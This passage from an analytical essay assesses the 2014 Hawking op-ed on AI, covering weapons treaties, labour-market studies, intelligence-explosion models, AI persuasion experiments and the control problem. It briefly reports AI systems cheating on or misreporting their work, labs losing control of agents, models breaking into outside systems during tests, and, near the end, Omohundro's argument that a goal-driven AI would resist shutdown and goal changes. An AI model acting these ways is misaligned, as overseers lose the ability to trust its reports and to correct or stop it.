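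Progress after that was slow. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a timeline of the talks, lists two more informal meetings, in 2015 and 2016, before governments set up a formal group of experts. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, that group recommended eleven guiding principles in 2019 and agreed to continue for another two years. By 2021 its members could not agree on any recommendations.

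Meanwhile the article's claim about the UN had become roughly true. In March 2019 António Guterres, Ban's successor, told the experts in a message published by UN Geneva (2019) that international law should prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement. He added that he knew of no country or armed force in favour of them. Even so, a treaty may be hard to reach, because governments can oppose "fully autonomous" weapons while defining the term to exclude the weapons they are developing.

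Russell warned GiveWell in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons "only require the combination of a few existing technologies", and that it would be easy to modify existing drones to hunt for targets by programmed criteria. In July 2026 a small winged Russian drone tried to reach a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall, and killed three civilians with its wreckage. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of New York Times reporting, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this and other drones say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the accusation, but if it is correct, these drones fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the near-term risk described in the article has become real.

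Four months later, governments met in Geneva for five days to review the convention. Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement before he left office at the end of the year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations, and that a clear majority favoured a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so it is unsurprising that he blames Russia and the United States. But his account of the drafting is precise, and it agrees on the outcome with the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

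Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, disputed wording filled the operative parts of the proposal, and on Friday night the majority gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still required governments to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and all three were gone by half past three. The final text committed governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028.

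Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Tegmark, whose 2014 article had mentioned a treaty campaign, complained to the Associated Press that governments were content just to talk for a fourteenth year.

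Løvold perhaps makes too much of the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". Governments told a UN committee in 2019 to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and five years later they had one. The more serious losses in November were the prohibitions and any promise of a binding result. The consensus rule is an even bigger obstacle, because any one of the 128 countries in the convention can block a text. Supporters of a ban could seek a treaty outside the convention, as campaigners did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties. Whether a ban without them is worth having depends on how far other countries' disapproval would restrain them, and both supporters and sceptics can cite the two earlier treaties as evidence.

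In 2014 Russell thought a meaningful treaty might still be possible, because military thinkers were divided about the weapons. But under the consensus rule, any one of the main military powers could block a treaty simply because it wanted to keep the weapons as an option, even if the powers didn't agree that they were useful.

### Great wealth and great dislocation

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, then both at MIT, published *The Second Machine Age* in January 2014. They argue that the steam engine overcame the limits of muscle power and that computers are now doing the same for mental power. Digital products cost almost nothing to copy, and inventors can keep combining them into new ones. Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore expect "bounty", meaning more and cheaper goods, but also "spread", a widening gap between those who do well and everyone else.

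Brynjolfsson and McAfee use photography as one example. Kodak employed about 145,000 people at its height, whereas a team of fifteen created Instagram, which soon had more than 130 million users. Users got a free service they liked, and a few people became very rich, but no employer of Kodak's size replaced the lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw a similar pattern in national figures. After adjusting for inflation, the typical American household's income fell from nearly $55,000 in 1999 to about $50,000 in 2011, while the economy grew.

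"Great wealth" is a fair summary of bounty, but "great dislocation" is not quite the same as spread, because a gap can widen while everybody keeps a job. The book gives wages at least as much attention as unemployment. It is also more hopeful than the op-ed's phrase suggests. Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend better schools and wage subsidies for low earners, and think that workers who learn to use the machines can prosper alongside them.

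*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, found that AI had so far had little effect on productivity or jobs. It surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, at firms of different sizes and industries. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent said that it had made no difference to their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The survey recorded executives' opinions of AI's effects rather than measuring those effects directly. But companies have had good reason to boast about AI to their shareholders, which makes so many reports of no effect easier to believe.

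Averages can hide losses among particular groups, and young workers seem to be the group to watch. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson himself, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used monthly records from the largest American payroll company to compare workers of different ages in jobs more and less exposed to AI, meaning how much of the work AI can do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a fall in sales, but it cannot fully exclude other explanations, such as technology companies hiring too many juniors during the pandemic and then stopping.

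In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, looked for the same effect in the American government's monthly household survey. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Young people seemed to be moving into exposed jobs about 14 per cent less often than in 2022, though that result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, so independent replication would be welcome. The two studies are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and graduates who take other work or stay at university are not counted as unemployed.

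Danish evidence suggests otherwise. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average, but their earnings and hours barely changed, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The results may not apply to the United States, and the study covers only the first two years of chatbots. But its records are unusually complete, and it is a good reason not to treat the American figures for 22-year-olds as evidence of a national crisis.

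AI's effect on productivity has been hard to measure even for programmers, who adopted it early. In 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced developers work through 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers now seemed to finish about 18 per cent sooner with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. By then many developers were refusing to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the experiment was probably missing the work on which AI helped most. Those developers presumably find AI useful, but their refusal doesn't measure how much more productive it makes them.

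These studies offer little evidence about the AI agents of late 2026, which can work alone for far longer than the chatbots of 2023. For now the evidence supports a weaker claim than the op-ed made, that AI saves a modest amount of time, has hardly any effect on most firms, and has plausibly reduced the number of first jobs for young people in a few occupations. The op-ed said only that AI "may" transform the economy in the "medium term", without giving a date, so these results don't refute it, and it is hard to say what results would.

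### Near and distant risks in one paragraph

The op-ed discusses weapons and jobs directly after warning that creating AI might be the last event in human history. This gives sceptical readers concrete risks to consider, since Human Rights Watch and two MIT economists were already worried about things that might happen within a few years. But these examples don't support the warning, because neither drones that choose their targets nor a shortage of jobs for graduates would normally end human history. Governments can negotiate over weapons and tax those who profit from automation, but neither measure would show engineers how to control a superintelligence. The authors partly acknowledge this two paragraphs later, when they separate the question of who controls AI from whether anyone can. Their complaint that hardly anyone is preparing also applies poorly to the nearer risks, because by May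 2014 autonomous weapons were the subject of a campaign and a diplomatic conference, and there was a bestselling book on the economics of automation.

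## The argument that superintelligence is possible and could arrive suddenly

The op-ed's long-term argument is that matter can compute better than a brain does, and that self-improving machines make "an explosive transition" possible. Most scientists would accept the first claim, which is about physics, but a reader can accept it and still doubt the second, which is about speed.

### What physics allows

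The human brain is the main evidence that physics permits superintelligence. It is about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter running on roughly 20 watts, and it evolved under constraints that an engineer can ignore. It had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food an ape could gather. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a transistor can switch billions of times. Evolution is therefore very unlikely to have found the best arrangement of matter that physics permits.

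The claim assumes that thinking is a kind of computation. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) mentions two respected critics of the idea that machines could have minds, Roger Penrose and John Searle. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce. If he is right, no ordinary computer will match a brain, but engineers might still learn to build devices that use the same processes. Searle, a philosopher, argues that running a program is not enough to understand anything. A machine could lack understanding in his sense and still outsmart a financial market, which is the kind of ability the op-ed is about. So the physical claim, which Tegmark had already made in almost the same words in his January essay, holds up fairly well against both objections.

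The argument that no law of physics rules out superintelligence survives partly because it claims so little. Physics permitted a jumbo jet in 1500, when nobody had an engine, aluminium or a theory of lift. Physicists can turn other metals into gold in a particle accelerator, but this costs far more than the gold is worth. Knowing that something is physically possible doesn't show what it will cost, how to make it or when it will arrive. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where most participants agreed that minds could exist outside biology but disagreed enormously about the hardware. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

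The op-ed also states that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which is more than its reasoning supports. Even if machines can surpass the human brain, they may face other limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. The op-ed's argument doesn't depend on there being no limits, since a machine could fall far short of every physical limit and still be far ahead of people.

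### Good and Vinge

In the passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

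The op-ed cites Good in a warning, but his paper begins by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The op-ed also dates his idea of an intelligence explosion a little late. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces it to a paper Good wrote in 1959 and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

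Good's reasoning supports a single improvement better than it supports an explosion. If people can build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can probably improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. But the improvements might shrink. Suppose the machine's successor is 10 per cent better, the next one is 5 per cent better than that, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements would continue forever, but no machine would be more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's mistake was the word "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

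Vinge first wrote about the singularity in a January 1983 column for the magazine Omni, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, he gave a longer statement at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, where he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His idea was broader than the op-ed's, since he thought superhuman intelligence might also come from computer networks, from people closely linked to computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. He expected this intelligence to create still greater intelligence in still less time, perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

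The op-ed gave no dates, but Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would fail to automate the design work needed to keep hardware improving, its performance would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

The op-ed is more cautious than either of its sources. Hawking and his co-authors say that the transition is possible and that machines "could" improve themselves, whereas Good had written "unquestionably" and Vinge had said that if the singularity can happen, it will. The cautious wording is easy to defend, but readers don't learn how likely the transition is or what that likelihood depends on.

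### A simple model of an explosion

A one-line equation shows what the chance depends on. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that AI does all the research that improves AI. Then

dI/dt = c·I^r

The left side is the speed at which I grows. The constant c sets the initial pace, here 0.1 per year. The exponent r is the return on intelligence put back into research, so doubling I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r. With r = 0.5, AI that is twice as intelligent improves itself only 1.4 times as fast, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. With r = 1 it improves twice as fast, and with r = 1.5 about 2.8 times as fast.

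| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

At r = 0.5 progress is steady and there is no explosion, even though every generation of AI builds a better one. At r = 1 growth is exponential, like compound interest. Above 1 the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and I reaches infinity at a definite date (year 20 for r = 1.5). Whether Good was right therefore depends on r, which he did not estimate and which does not appear in the op-ed.

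The table also helps explain why the transition might be sudden. After five years the three columns differ by less than 15 per cent, and machine intelligence is so vague a quantity that anyone measuring it could easily mistake one column for another. In the r = 1.5 column, nearly all the growth comes in the last year or two. Someone who waited for clear evidence of an explosion would have very little time to respond.

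Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail somewhere. It treats r as constant, although the easiest improvements probably come first, and it has no ceiling on I. It also leaves out any slowdown from shortages of computing power, data or money.

Ord points out a less familiar omission, which he calls the generation time. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but somebody has to design, train and test a system before it can help to build the next. If that takes some minimum time, I never reaches infinity, however large r is. Suppose that with r = 1.5 the improvements arrive only once a year, in a single jump. By year 20, I has reached about 53 instead of infinity. By year 25 it is about 5,900, so the delay offers little protection.

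Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while the generation time was falling, become a very fast exponential once that time could fall no further, and then level off. That would still be an explosive transition in the op-ed's sense. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects infinite intelligence, though critics who call it absurd are right about the mathematics.

### Whether the returns are high enough

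The most serious objection is that r is probably below 1, because discoveries get harder. Chip-making, farming and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) had already noted that the problem had received little attention, and proposed that each side write down its assumed return curves so that others could test them against history. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four institutes the op-ed praises, so the authors could have pointed readers to the problem.

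Supporters of the intelligence explosion argument reply that AI differs from farming because AI can do the research that improves it. Better AI software lets the same computers run more or better automated researchers, and an explosion depends on whether their number grows faster than the difficulty of the work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate of how many there could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. That computing power could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies currently employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost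 no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

Chan and colleagues then ask how quickly such a workforce could speed up AI research, using values of λ and β that economists Ho and Whitfill estimated in 2025 from the field's history. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work on it, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, the exponent in the simple model is 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Across three areas of AI research, the central estimates of λ/β range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes the exponent about 1.39.

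That is enough for an explosion. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. With an exponent of 1.39, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If this pattern continued for ever, efficiency would become infinite about two months later, which strongly suggests that the model stops working around then. Chan and colleagues say that it breaks down in the limit.

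The estimates are shaky in other ways. For two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, but computing power was growing rapidly at the same time, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The standard version of the model assumes that researchers duplicate each other's work and keeps λ at or below 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the ratio between the two quantities makes the tenfold speed-up take about 23 months instead of 17. The high λ therefore affects the timing more than the conclusion, but the ratio itself could easily be wrong.

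### Computing power and experiments

Another objection is that ideas about AI are worth little until someone tests them, and tests need computers. If AI research is limited mainly by computing power, millions of automated researchers would mostly be waiting for their experiments to run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this question by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as the price of each changed between 2014 and 2024. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

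Whitfill and Wu's two models lead to opposite conclusions. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they counted experiments close in size to the largest current AI models, it was about −0.1. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the leading AI models grew so fast that each full-scale experiment became more expensive.

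Neither result deserves much confidence. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing each company used to train its models. A constant error in that fraction would matter little, but if the fraction changed over the decade, as it may well have, the second result could be badly wrong.

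The important question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. They already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and better methods might let them predict more. But the value of some improvements only becomes clear at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when a company has a lot of computing power. A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning some teams more computers and others more staff, but that would be expensive.

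Training time and a shortage of data may also limit progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can get unless companies keep improving a model they have already trained. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems get around this shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. This works less well in biology, where finding out whether an attempt succeeded may require testing it on an animal or a patient.

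### Intelligence as a single number

The simple model and the phrase "superhuman intelligence" both treat intelligence as one quantity. Many critics reject this because people and machines have many separate abilities, and a system can be excellent at algebra but very bad at folding laundry.

Ord thinks there is a deeper problem than choosing which abilities to count, because the numbers may be arbitrary even where everyone agrees on a ranking. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which measures players' strength. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially if one measures their odds of beating a fixed opponent instead. So the value of r depends partly on the researcher's choice of scale, which may be the only reason a graph curves upwards.

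There are two reasonable replies. First, Ord shows that some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. For example, if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The second reply is that an explosion requires only skill at AI research, not general intelligence, and one can measure that skill by how fast the research goes. Good's own argument depended on a single ability, designing machines.

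A problem with the second reply is that if the feedback loop runs on skill at AI research, the explosion might produce machines that are superb at AI research and little else. Vinge saw a version of this problem in 1993, when he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making a program run faster, from broad ones, such as judging which problems are worth solving. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow abilities at first. The op-ed assumes an acceleration in broad abilities, because it describes machines manipulating leaders and designing weapons, which have little to do with efficient code. Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, for instance if an AI system working on efficiency discovered how to make machines learn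 new tasks from very few examples.

### AI at work on AI

In 2014 all of this was theory, since AI contributed almost nothing to AI research. By late 2026 its contribution can be measured. In early 2025 Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote a few per cent of the code the company accepted into its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

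Code is only one part of research, and more of it is not always better. Chan and colleagues cite a more informative measure from Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completes by itself under only high-level human supervision. That share rose sharply, from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but the effect on the pace of research may still be small. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Tasks that resist automation can therefore limit the acceleration until quite late, and then stop limiting it rather abruptly.

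AI has also begun to contribute judgement. Anthropic compared its systems with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on their work or misreport it.

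Cunningham and colleagues make the most careful attempt to judge whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They estimate that progress would accelerate, even with no growth in staff or computers, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

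Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' assessments of themselves. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But the return seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months, and a company would be unlikely to devote so much more to them unless they were becoming more useful.

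Cunningham and colleagues are also less optimistic than Chan and colleagues about the returns to research. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of AI software both roughly triple every year, which implies a return of about 1, the border between progress that fades and progress that accelerates. So the evidence suggests that no explosion is under way, but it does not settle whether full automation would start one. Anthropic takes much the same position. It says that AI cannot yet build its own successor unaided and that this outcome is "not inevitable", but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

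### Proofs of famous problems

The op-ed raised the possibility of machines "out-inventing human researchers", and in mathematics this has begun to happen. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to even approximate the best solution to many practical problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean. In early December djbinder (2026), in the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved during six months of such AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

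These results are strong evidence about what AI can do but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. Mathematics suits current methods because a computer can check each attempt at a proof. In mid-September, Cunningham and colleagues had raised the possibility that AI would solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields remained sluggish. AI research lies somewhere in between. It has many clear measures of success, such as how much computing power a model needs to reach a given score, but taking those measurements requires experiments, and a proof in pure mathematics does not reduce the resources those experiments need.

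Still, the proofs weaken one familiar argument against superintelligence, that machines can only recombine what people already know. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's main AI laboratory, was right when she told the Washington Post in 2015 that people were still better than robots at creative, abstract thinking. But according to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof contains a completely new construction.

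### "The coming decades"

Rus was not worried about the singularity. "It rarely comes up," she said. According to the same article, which The Week reprinted, most full-time AI researchers thought fears like Tegmark's were premature, and many compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that superintelligence is very far away and that nobody needs to work on it yet.

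The forecast was reasonable in 2014, when self-driving cars still struggled in the rain and Good's prediction of superintelligence in the twentieth century had already failed. It looks much worse twelve years later. Chan and colleagues think that AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, and that policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create deep learning, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whereas Russell was the only AI researcher who signed the op-ed.

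Part of their case is a trend measured by METR, which times how long skilled people need for various computer tasks, then finds the length of task that AI can usually complete. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will manage projects that take a person several months. Ord cautions that the measure depends heavily on reliability. A system that never made a mistake on METR's tasks would have an infinite score, but might still be worse than a person at learning something new.

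Forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records whether the growth of AI's effective computing power would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was a 20 per cent chance, and the other group's was 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark sees unpublished evidence, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

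AI researchers as a group have long taken the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously than the joke about Mars suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years of AI doing nearly all research. The median answer was between 41 and 60 per cent, and it had barely changed since 2016. This is compatible with what Rus and her colleagues said, since someone can think the argument is about as likely as not to be correct and still expect the machines it requires to be a long way off.

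The op-ed's "coming decades" was a good choice of words. It predicted only that recent achievements would probably "pale against what the coming decades will bring", and for Siri and the computer that won *Jeopardy!* this came true within about a decade. Superintelligence has not arrived, and with Vinge's deadline of 2030 now close, he may yet be wrong. But the op-ed's alien analogy implied that superintelligence would arrive between the 2030s and the 2060s, which many experts in 2014 thought a wild guess and which now looks cautious.

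Even in 2014, the advice not to worry yet was less well supported than the forecast. People would see overcrowding on Mars coming for generations, because every settler would have to arrive by rocket or be born there. But an intelligence explosion might look like ordinary progress until shortly before the end, as in the first rows of the table. When to start preparing therefore depends on how long preparation takes, and in 2014 nobody knew how long it would take to learn to control such a machine.

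## The claim that the outcome depends on whether AI can be controlled

Hawking and his co-authors write in The Independent that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This contrast, which sums up their main worry, explains why they saw superintelligence as a different kind of danger from drones or unemployment. But people would struggle to control a machine only if it did things they didn't want, and the authors never say why it would.

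### Who controls AI and whether anyone can

When a government launches a drone that picks its own targets, the harm depends largely on the government. A careful government may refuse to buy such weapons, and voters or courts can sometimes restrain a reckless one. But if nobody could correct a machine or switch it off, its owner's intentions would hardly matter, because no owner, kind or cruel, could control it.

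One objection to this claim is that ownership also matters in the long term. If engineers solved the control problem, so that a superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted, a dictator could use it to stay in power permanently.

At least two of the four had seen this. In his January essay, Tegmark attributed the powers of superhuman AI to "whoever or whatever" controlled it. Russell discussed with GiveWell a superintelligent "theorem-prover" that could judge whether statements were true but not act on them. The danger would come mainly from what people did with its answers, so the key question would be who was allowed to have one. He thought the restrictions on nuclear technology might serve as a model, because building such a machine would take a lot of equipment and expertise. His lecture slides also warn that a machine's goals might match those of "a nefarious subgroup".

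The op-ed's sentence is logically right as a claim about which question comes first, since it makes no difference who owns a machine that nobody can control. In practice, though, the two questions affect each other. A company that is afraid of losing a race has a reason to skip safety tests, so who builds a superintelligence may partly determine whether anyone can control it.

The sentence's claim about the short term has held up better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and other harmful purposes. The danger in these cases came from the people giving the instructions. But in 2026 AI companies discovered that they had lost control of some of their own agents, something the op-ed had treated as a problem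 for the distant future.

### The four powers

Of the four powers imagined in the op-ed, AI has come closest to out-inventing human researchers, at least in mathematics. The evidence on markets, persuasion and weapons is more mixed.

Trading software was beating most people long before 2014. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the Medallion Fund, whose computers look for small patterns in prices, earned about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But in the "flash crash" of 2010, according to The Week, ultrafast trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes, before it rebounded.

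The op-ed's phrase "outsmarting financial markets" presumably refers to a machine so far ahead of other traders that it could get as much money as it needed. Rivals with equally good AI would compete away most of the profit, so markets might remain hard to outsmart if superintelligence arrived gradually and many firms had it.

There is now good experimental evidence on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They published their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, without knowing whether it was an AI or a person, and rated the proposal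 again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations with persuaders lasted about 14 minutes.

The AI did better than the human side, although the researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

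| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by about 21 pence.

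AI seems to have won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

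This ability is superhuman, but much more limited than out-manipulating human leaders. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, whereas a president has advisers, rivals and settled interests. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last, which matters if leaders come to consult AI every day.

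The researchers also told the AI what to argue for, so their experiments are mostly about the power of whoever controls it. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could shift towards those who can afford the best systems, or the companies that build the systems and decide which positions they defend. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals.

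The op-ed's phrase about weapons that people "cannot even understand" describes attacks that experts could not explain even with the evidence. The Russian drones that allegedly choose their own targets do not fit this description, because Ukrainian investigators could take the wreckage apart and explain it. Hacking may be a closer case. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. Even so, investigators could reconstruct the attacks from the records.

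### Why a machine would act against people

A chess program can beat any human player, but nobody worries about controlling it. To show that the four powers would be dangerous, the article needed to explain why a very capable machine would do something people don't want. It doesn't, although researchers had been offering an explanation for at least six years.

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it could foresee that happening, it would try to prevent it. It would also try to get more computing power and, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), money for chess books and tutors. Finally, it would protect its goal. Omohundro says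 a machine that loved books would resist being changed to want to burn them, because it would then work against what it values now. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, but that some adults in his audiences stood up and screamed at him.

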